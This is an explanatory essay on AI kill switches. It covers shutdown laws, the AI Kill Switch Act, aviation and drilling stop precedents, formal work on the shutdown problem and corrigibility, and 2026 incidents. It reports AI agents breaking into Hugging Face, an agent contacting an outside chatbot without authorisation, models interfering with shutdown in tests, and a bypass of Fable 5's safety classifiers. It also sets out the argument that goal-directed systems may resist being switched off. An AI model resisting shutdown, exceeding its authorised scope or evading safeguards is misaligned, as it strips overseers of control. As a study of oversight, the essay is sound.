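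Even once the duties apply, a benefits agency in the EU would have trouble meeting them. The supplier writes the instructions and the agency can't inspect the model, so it has to detect the risk from its own cases. No public authority may press the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they can give the company up to 15 working days to do so. In that time, the misread housing rule would produce another 3,000 wrongful refusals. A claimant may complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

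In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. This is one of only two provisions Perez found that are triggered by the danger itself and don't leave the company to judge whether it exists. The other is a temporary power in Vietnam over systems that were already running when its law took effect. But no single agency is responsible for using the Korean power, and Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to implement it.

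China's rules mainly concern information. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators usually suspend a service only after issuing warnings and ordering the provider to correct the problem. The 2026 measures on human-like AI, which cover services such as companion chatbots, go somewhat further by requiring providers to act on major security threats and keep the relevant records.

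No law in the survey applies to the servers, chips or power supply that a deployed agent runs on, and none specifies who may authorise a restart. Many countries, including the United Kingdom as of July 2026, have no binding AI statute.

American states mostly require reports. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

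### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by October.

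According to Anadolu Agency, the proposal covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Companies would have to maintain several ways of intervening, from blocking an account or disabling one capability to shutting the model down.

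The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Some of these incidents involve loss of control, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Others involve unintended behaviour that has caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses. The order must be proportionate, so the Secretary might first tell the company to limit access or reduce computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

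Companies that fail to maintain the controls could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and those that defy an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day. The higher fine would probably deter a company whose model brings in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but it might not deter one whose model brings in $10 billion a year (about $27 million a day).

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. According to Perez, the Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If a stop costs $50 million a day, a company that did nothing wrong could lose $250 million while the Secretary reconsiders.

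The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its emergency powers generally apply to behaviour outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. One of the models was also unreleased, so it was not earning revenue from outside users.

### The case for a public power to stop AI

The main argument for a public power to order a stop is that a company's stopping threshold can differ from society's. Suppose that a company would bear the whole $50 million cost of a stop but expects to pay for only a tenth of the $2 billion in harm. Its threshold is 50 / (0.5 × 200), or 50%, ten times society's. A company that judged both the danger and its own interests correctly could therefore keep running a system with a 40% chance of disaster.

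Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Perez offers some evidence that a lack of authority matters in practice. He had two AI models classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and resolved some of their disagreements himself. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, and he attributes its absence to a lack of legal authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126.

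This is weaker support for a kill switch law than it looks. Under Perez's coding rules, harms such as deepfakes spread on platforms automatically counted as legal gaps, and one of the two models cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The pattern was reversed for incidents involving autonomous systems, which had 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. So for agents, the duty to build and maintain a way to stop them may matter more than the power to order a stop.

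### Abuse, false assurance and vague triggers

A government that can shut down an AI service can also threaten to do so, for instance if a company criticises it or refuses a contract. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called such a power "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. He was particularly worried about freedom of speech, since people use these systems to communicate and find information. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of fears that it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

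The bill's list of incidents and its route to a court would limit abuse somewhat. Its most serious omission is a time limit on orders, without which a government could keep a company waiting indefinitely. Perez would have each order state its reasons, specify what the company must do to resume, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the risk of abuse, because governments can already use laws meant for other purposes, as the United States did with its export-control order in June.

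Thierer also expects false assurance, because companies that would otherwise have competed on safety might only meet the government's minimum standard. He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Reason itself compares the bill with American regulation of commercial drones, and argues that years of approvals let China dominate that market. The comparison is not very close, since the bill would require companies to have controls but not to seek approval before releasing a model. Thierer's worry about speed is more convincing, because the Secretary has to establish that an incident occurred before ordering anything.

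The triggers are also hard to write. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A stop ordered only after ten deaths comes too late to avert much of the harm, but a law that acts on warning signs has to define them. One of the bill's triggers is a system pursuing a goal that its developer never intended, which might describe a plot against its operators or an ordinary bug. Another is a system concealing its capabilities, but officials would have no evidence of this if the system did it well.

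Some failures have no single moment that could trigger a stop, because an agent takes one reasonable-looking step after another until it has gone too far. Automatic monitoring may help with these. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) in which a monitor that tracked the sequence of steps caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. This suggests that a law could require monitoring for patterns across steps, though this one result may not hold for other agents.

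American law gives the aviation regulator a general power to act in an emergency, rather than a complete list of the dangers that justify action. The regulator must afterwards explain its order and defend it in court. A similar AI law could describe the danger broadly and limit how long each order lasts.

A newer objection is that shutting down an AI system might wrong it. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for other reasons. If they do, someone might go to court on a system's behalf. Such a claim would have little legal basis at present, and a 2024 Utah law bars the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The moral claim also seems weaker against a stop than against deletion, since people can restart a system if they have kept its weights.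 Operators may still want to read an agent's reports before stopping it, in case it is holding back doubtful payments, for example, but giving it a veto would defeat the purpose of a kill switch.

### What a court can undo

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US Department of the Interior responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. Perez quotes him calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

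The companies gained little from winning, because the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt of court and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2013 because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium. A court can therefore strike down a stop without preventing the government from ordering it again.

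The case also shows that the losses from a stop are hard to estimate. One legal study that Perez cites put them at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, while a federal report in September 2010 had estimated that the moratorium might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000. If *C* is uncertain by a factor of five, the stopping threshold is equally uncertain.

The judge's objection would apply about as strongly to an order that halted every advanced AI model because one had failed. It is much weaker against an order that halts only copies of the model that failed. Rigs differ in equipment and crews, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them.

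### Conditions for restarting

Regulators used this reasoning when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Europe followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. It did not yet know the cause, but it had preliminary evidence that the crashes were similar. It let aircraft already in the air complete their flights.

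The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. Flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and the pilots could not counteract it. Boeing had to change the software, the FAA had to review the changes, and pilots needed new training. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, twenty months after imposing it, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly.

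The FAA let aircraft return once a modification was shown to have removed the danger, without requiring a complete explanation of the fault. It had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and allowed flights to resume once airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method. Investigators published their final report on one of the battery fires in late 2014, long after the aircraft were back in service.

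The drilling moratorium worked differently, because it was due to end after six months whether or not the rigs had become safer. A fixed date gives companies certainty, but the danger may remain when the stop ends. Requiring companies to meet a condition before restarting addresses the danger, but the stop could last for ever if the regulator never agrees that they have met it. Perez's proposal combines the two by naming the conditions for restarting and making the order lapse if officials don't renew it.

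Clear conditions for restarting also make it easier to justify stopping. If an organisation can recognise a false stop and reverse it in an hour, a stop that would have cost $50 million over a day costs about $2 million. The regulator's threshold then falls from 5% to about 0.2%, so she can justify acting on much weaker evidence.

The benefits agency could write its restart conditions in advance. After a stop, its 100 remaining caseworkers decide 2,500 claims a day, and the corrected agent can process the same claims without its answers taking effect. If the agent still wrongly refused one claim in 1,000, the chance of finding no wrongful refusals among 3,000 claims would be about 5%. The agency can therefore get fairly strong evidence in a little over a day if it chooses mostly housing claims, where the fault was. Any one of the three keyholders could order the stop, but two should have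 to agree to the restart, and neither of them should work for the unit that runs the agent. The agent would then restart at 500 claims a day.

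## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

Someone with the authority to stop an AI system may still fail if the system resists. The benefits agency can cancel its agent's keys regardless of what the model writes, but a more capable agent might create spare keys beforehand or persuade a caseworker that the stop is a mistake. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such a system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him. For about a decade, researchers have used mathematical models to study when a system would behave this way.

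### How a goal can lead a system to avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gives it a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises Omohundro's view that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to protect itself from shutdown, guard its goal against changes, gather resources and improve its own efficiency, because these help with almost any goal.

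The argument doesn't require fear or consciousness. Suppose a program picks whichever plan would let it decide the most claims today. It would decide 5,000 claims under a plan that leaves a noon shutdown in place and 10,000 under one that postpones the shutdown until evening. It picks the second plan for the same reason it would pick a faster server. In this literature, words such as "prefer" and "incentive" refer only to this kind of ranking of plans.

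However, staying on may help a system with one goal but conflict with another. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody can predict whether a system will resist shutdown without knowing its other goals and their weights. If the program also subtracts 6,000 points for delaying a shutdown that people ordered, the second plan scores only 4,000 and the program picks the first.

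Training might not produce the right weights. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training. They show that, under this assumption, the system would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations, because more of those goals favour continuing to operate. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models generalise from experience. For example, he says that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

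Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad cautions that these tests involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions can remove the behaviour, so the tests are weak evidence of what a system would do when the stakes are high.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

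Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person blocks the action in the four out of ten cases where it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even though its only goal is to help her.

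Now suppose the person misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds the value of 2 for acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If she errs half the time, deferring is worth 1.

The same calculation works for any probability *p* that the action is good. Deferring is better than acting only if *e*, the person's chance of misjudging the action, is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% certain the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no incentive to defer, because deferring to a perfect judge is worth the same as acting and deferring to anyone else is worth less.

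Sometimes an AI system should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to them more attractive than it would be if their error rate were fixed.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, giving the robot an incentive to defer reduced value more when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

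It is unclear how often real systems have this kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that they normally treat their goals as settled, in which case the game gives them little reason to defer. But it also mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable.

### Wrong assumptions about what people want

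The game assumes that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a robot a difficult open problem in itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if programmers make a small mistake in the attempt.

In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's model of those preferences. A system with this error rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the person wants. It learns something about the person's preferences from a shutdown order, but its ranking doesn't change, so it carries on.

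The fault and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, which produces an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of cases can produce an average gain of at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the system at all. An off switch that the system can ignore doesn't help her.

If programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the expected value rises to 0.9. The human overseer orders the safe action, gains 1 when the system works, and shuts it down if it disobeys. But this fails if a faulty system can avoid reaching the point where the overseer could stop it. Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. A large reward is useless because even a properly working system would shut itself down to get it. A reward that exactly replaces what the system would have gained by continuing works only if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the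 system. If it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, for instance by reusing the switch's hardware for its task, it will do so.

### Obedience to people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot that always obeys can do worse than one that sometimes disobeys. In their model, a person gives orders and the robot works out her preferences from them. The best possible robot follows every order only if she never makes mistakes. Otherwise it gains by sometimes disobeying, and the more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual gain.

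This holds only if the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations, robots whose models left out things that mattered to the person obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. For example, an agent that measures only speed and accuracy might treat an order to slow down as a mistake because it has no measure of the distress that refusals cause. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more and still did well.

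Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first few orders without exception and compare them with what it would have done. If the two often differ, its model of what the person wants is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Carey replies that this check fails if the robot can't distinguish two actions that matter to the person. The robot would seem to predict her orders perfectly, then keep doing the wrong thing.

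Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. The case for obedience is probably stronger for stop orders than for other orders. If a caseworker stops the benefits agent needlessly, the agency can restart it, but if the agent refuses to stop, it may do permanent harm. The exception is a system such as hospital ventilation, where stopping is itself dangerous.

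### What the person cannot see

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

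| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when it shares the person's goals exactly and she reasons perfectly.

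Giving the person more information doesn't always help. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. When she knows the whole number, it should ask about just one of the two types of code. She can then tell from a request which type it has, and her extra knowledge lets her use that hint. Asking less often raises the expected value from 1 to 1.33.

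If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. The benefits agency could therefore require its agent to attach the full evidence to each proposal. The agency could also give up the extra 0.75 and have the agent always ask, since in practice the agency can't be sure that the agent shares its goals.

### Learning to avoid the button

A system might also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) aimed to ensure that such a program would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

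Whether an AI system would let itself be switched off depends on how it learns. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 points on a short route, but a guard there stops it half the time, in which case it earns nothing. A longer route with no guard earns 8. The algorithm Sarsa learns from what the robot actually does next, including what the guard makes it do. It rates the short route at 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route and avoid the guard. Another algorithm, Q-learning, rates each step by the best action available next, even if the guard then prevents that action. It rates the short route at 10, so the robot keeps using it.

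Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and Sarsa can easily be made so. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that interruptions can become more frequent over time but can't be constant, because the program still has to learn its task.

This solves a narrower problem than the off-switch game does. It prevents interruptions from distorting what a program learns, but a system that can plan ahead may work out what it would lose in a shutdown without ever experiencing one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers now commonly use to train language models, are not safely interruptible unless modified.

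### Thornley's trade-off

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems suggest that these requirements are hard to combine, even for systems that meet seemingly innocuous conditions.

The first theorem covers a system that can leave the button alone or change the chance that someone presses it. Suppose the system values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. If interfering cuts the chance to 10%, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the system would give up as much as 2.4 to interfere. If it valued shutdown at 12, it would try to raise the chance of a press instead. Only a system that values both outcomes equally has no reason to change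 the chance.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, describes a trade-off in which patience makes a system more useful but harder to stop. Organisations want patient systems for long projects, but the more weight a system gives to the distant future, the more it will give up to manipulate the shutdown button. A system that earns one unit a day and counts only the next ten days would give up at most 10 units to avoid shutdown, while one that counts the next thousand days would give up as much as 1,000.

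Thorstad objects to the condition that the system be indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button. He compares the system to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous. The objection is a good one for a system that already gives weight to human requests, but people may need the button most when training has failed to produce such a system.

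As a remedy, Thornley proposes a system with no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. It compares only outcomes in which it runs for equally long. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple game-playing programs to behave nearly this way. Thorstad argues that such a system can perform much worse. Suppose a program can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a longer one. If it chooses the length at random, it collects 50.5 on average, about half the maximum. A business might accept that loss in a system that could do great harm, but probably not in one that books meeting rooms.

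### A system whose main goal is its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second. A weak system can't reach its off switch, so it does the work. A system more capable than its developers expected reaches the switch and turns itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

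Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system this way, provided that four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is already enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system shuts itself down immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

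The last assumption is the weak point. A company whose expensive new model keeps turning itself off has a reason to try again with a switch that is harder for the model to reach. *The Law of Stop* points out that no engineer can guarantee that people will stop, and Conitzer worries about an arms race in which developers take ever larger risks.

The third assumption may fail too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns reward for steps towards shutdown and so stays on to keep earning it. Even if a system does work out how to turn itself off, the shutdown could cause trouble if people have come to depend on it by then. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among several and warns that it should not give developers false confidence.

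### What this means for design

All these methods depend on things inside a system that people can't yet check reliably, such as the goal it has learned. Corrigibility is still worth pursuing, partly because it can provide things that a switch can't. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, treats a system's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown. Carey and Everitt also want the system to keep people well enough informed to know when to stop it, and to ensure that stopping does no harm. A corrigible benefits agent would report its odd refusals and hand over its holds on doubtful payments before it stopped.

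People need an off switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong, so the switch should not depend on the rest of the system working. Carey recommends a shutdown module that can override everything else and is small and simple enough for engineers to verify. He adds that the system must have no incentive to remove the module. That depends on the system's goals, so the module should also be somewhere the system can't reach.

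The agency could ask its agent to report unfinished work, then cancel the agent's keys after five minutes whether or not it has reported. A corrigible agent would use the time to make the stop safer, but the delay could also let an agent that is avoiding shutdown interfere. If the agency suspects interference, it should cancel the keys without warning and reconstruct the unfinished work from its own records.

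## Will those who hold the switch use it?

Even if the benefits agency's agent never resists a stop, a manager still has to order one. She may have the access, the authority and good evidence of a fault, and still let the agent run until Friday because she dreads the backlog. There is now some evidence on how often people who can stop an AI system do so.

### How often people have stopped harmful systems

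Most of the evidence comes from the study in which Perez had two AI models classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The May 2026 version holds 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his questions, and the models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

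In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Apologies, later patches, lawsuits and withdrawals after the harm was complete did not count as stops. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people imagine a kill switch to be, stopped it in only 32.

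Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 632 lacked either the legal authority or the technology for one. Which was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Some of the physical harms involved chatbots and similar systems rather than accidents with machines. These made up 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly cases where people hurt themselves or followed bad medical advice.

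In the other 340 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. Since somebody acted in 241 incidents, this suggests that people used an available stop about four times in ten. That figure is rough, because the two models initially agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents, and Perez says it was hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The classification doesn't show why nobody acted, so the 340 incidents include cases where people never noticed the harm and cases where they noticed but preferred to carry on.

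The database also misses many cases in which a company quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone, because journalists had nothing to report. The true rate is therefore probably higher than four in ten. The database also overrepresents recent and highly visible harms, such as deepfakes.

Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often, in 32% of incidents involving agents compared with 18% of those involving simple tools. The figure for agents comes from only 120 incidents, and Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous.

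Some individual cases suggest that people are less willing to switch off a system they depend on. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay, which nobody relied on, offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. American courts had made COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, part of how they decided on bail and sentences, and they went on using it for years after journalists had documented its racial skew.

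### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models that their developer, Anthropic, wanted to keep running. The two, released on 9 June, were versions of the same model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help with a cyberattack.

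Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then happened to mention it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day, 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

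Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that at one o'clock officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. Anthropic did not do so, and that afternoon the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone, and by about ten that evening users had lost access to Fable 5.

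The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the evidence as a verbal account of one narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models that Anthropic later tested could reproduce the demonstration, including some much weaker ones.

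An official told Axios that the government did not regard rival models as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same bypass, according to a Semafor report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

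The published evidence favours Anthropic on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought the response was far out of proportion to Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. Anthropic may still have been wrong to refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, rejects the government's evidence entirely but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, because officials who claim an emergency deserve some deference. Such deference seems sensible when a company can reverse a withdrawal within days. A short voluntary pause might have done Anthropic less harm than the 19 days it ended up losing.

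Customers got no warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped partway through a task, and that companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Customers had little prospect of compensation. A legal article on Mondaq points out that, under Anthropic's standard terms, the company isn't liable for customers' losses when it suspends a service that the law prohibits.

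However, the order probably did limited damage overall. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) doubted that any European company had yet built its whole business around the two models. The same order might have done far more harm a year later.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

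The government had little to lose by ordering this stop, because Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all of the cost. Anthropic had much more to lose, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Each side acted as we would expect given its incentives, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how dangerous the model was.

### Companies that stopped their own work

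In the July attack, Hugging Face didn't need to know where the intrusion came from before stopping it, since an intruder in a company's own computers is reason enough to block it, and doing so has little downside. But although Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, it could protect only its own systems. OpenAI had a more powerful switch that could have stopped the agents themselves, but it had no reason to use it because it did not yet know that they were responsible.

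OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 20 September an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without authorisation, and OpenAI stopped that training run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days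 later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic paused work too. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

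So companies will sometimes stop even when stopping sets them back, and critics who expected them never to do so were wrong. But these cases are a fairly easy test, because the companies mostly stopped internal work or held back a product that customers did not yet have, and they acted after real incidents, with regulators and journalists watching. It is much less clear what they would do if an ambiguous test result that no outsider had seen cast doubt on a model thousands of firms were already using.

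### Why people may not believe a threat to stop

A threat to stop the agent can be useful even if nobody carries it out. If the benefits agency's supplier expects to lose its contract after a bad month, it has a reason to check its updates carefully. But the supplier can ignore the threat if it thinks the agency can't manage without the agent.

The threat to stop the system becomes less believable as the agency grows more dependent on it, because the supplier can also calculate the agency's stopping threshold. That threshold was 5% when a day's stop cost £100,000. If the agency dismisses its remaining caseworkers and the cost rises to £1 million, the threshold becomes 50%.

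Whole countries may be moving in the same direction. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports a Danish government forecast that AI will free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. Denmark's digitalisation minister admits that the country has naively bought platforms it doesn't control. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that many European companies still put performance ahead of independence from American suppliers after the June shutdown. That choice makes a future shutdown more disruptive, though it may be reasonable for each company.

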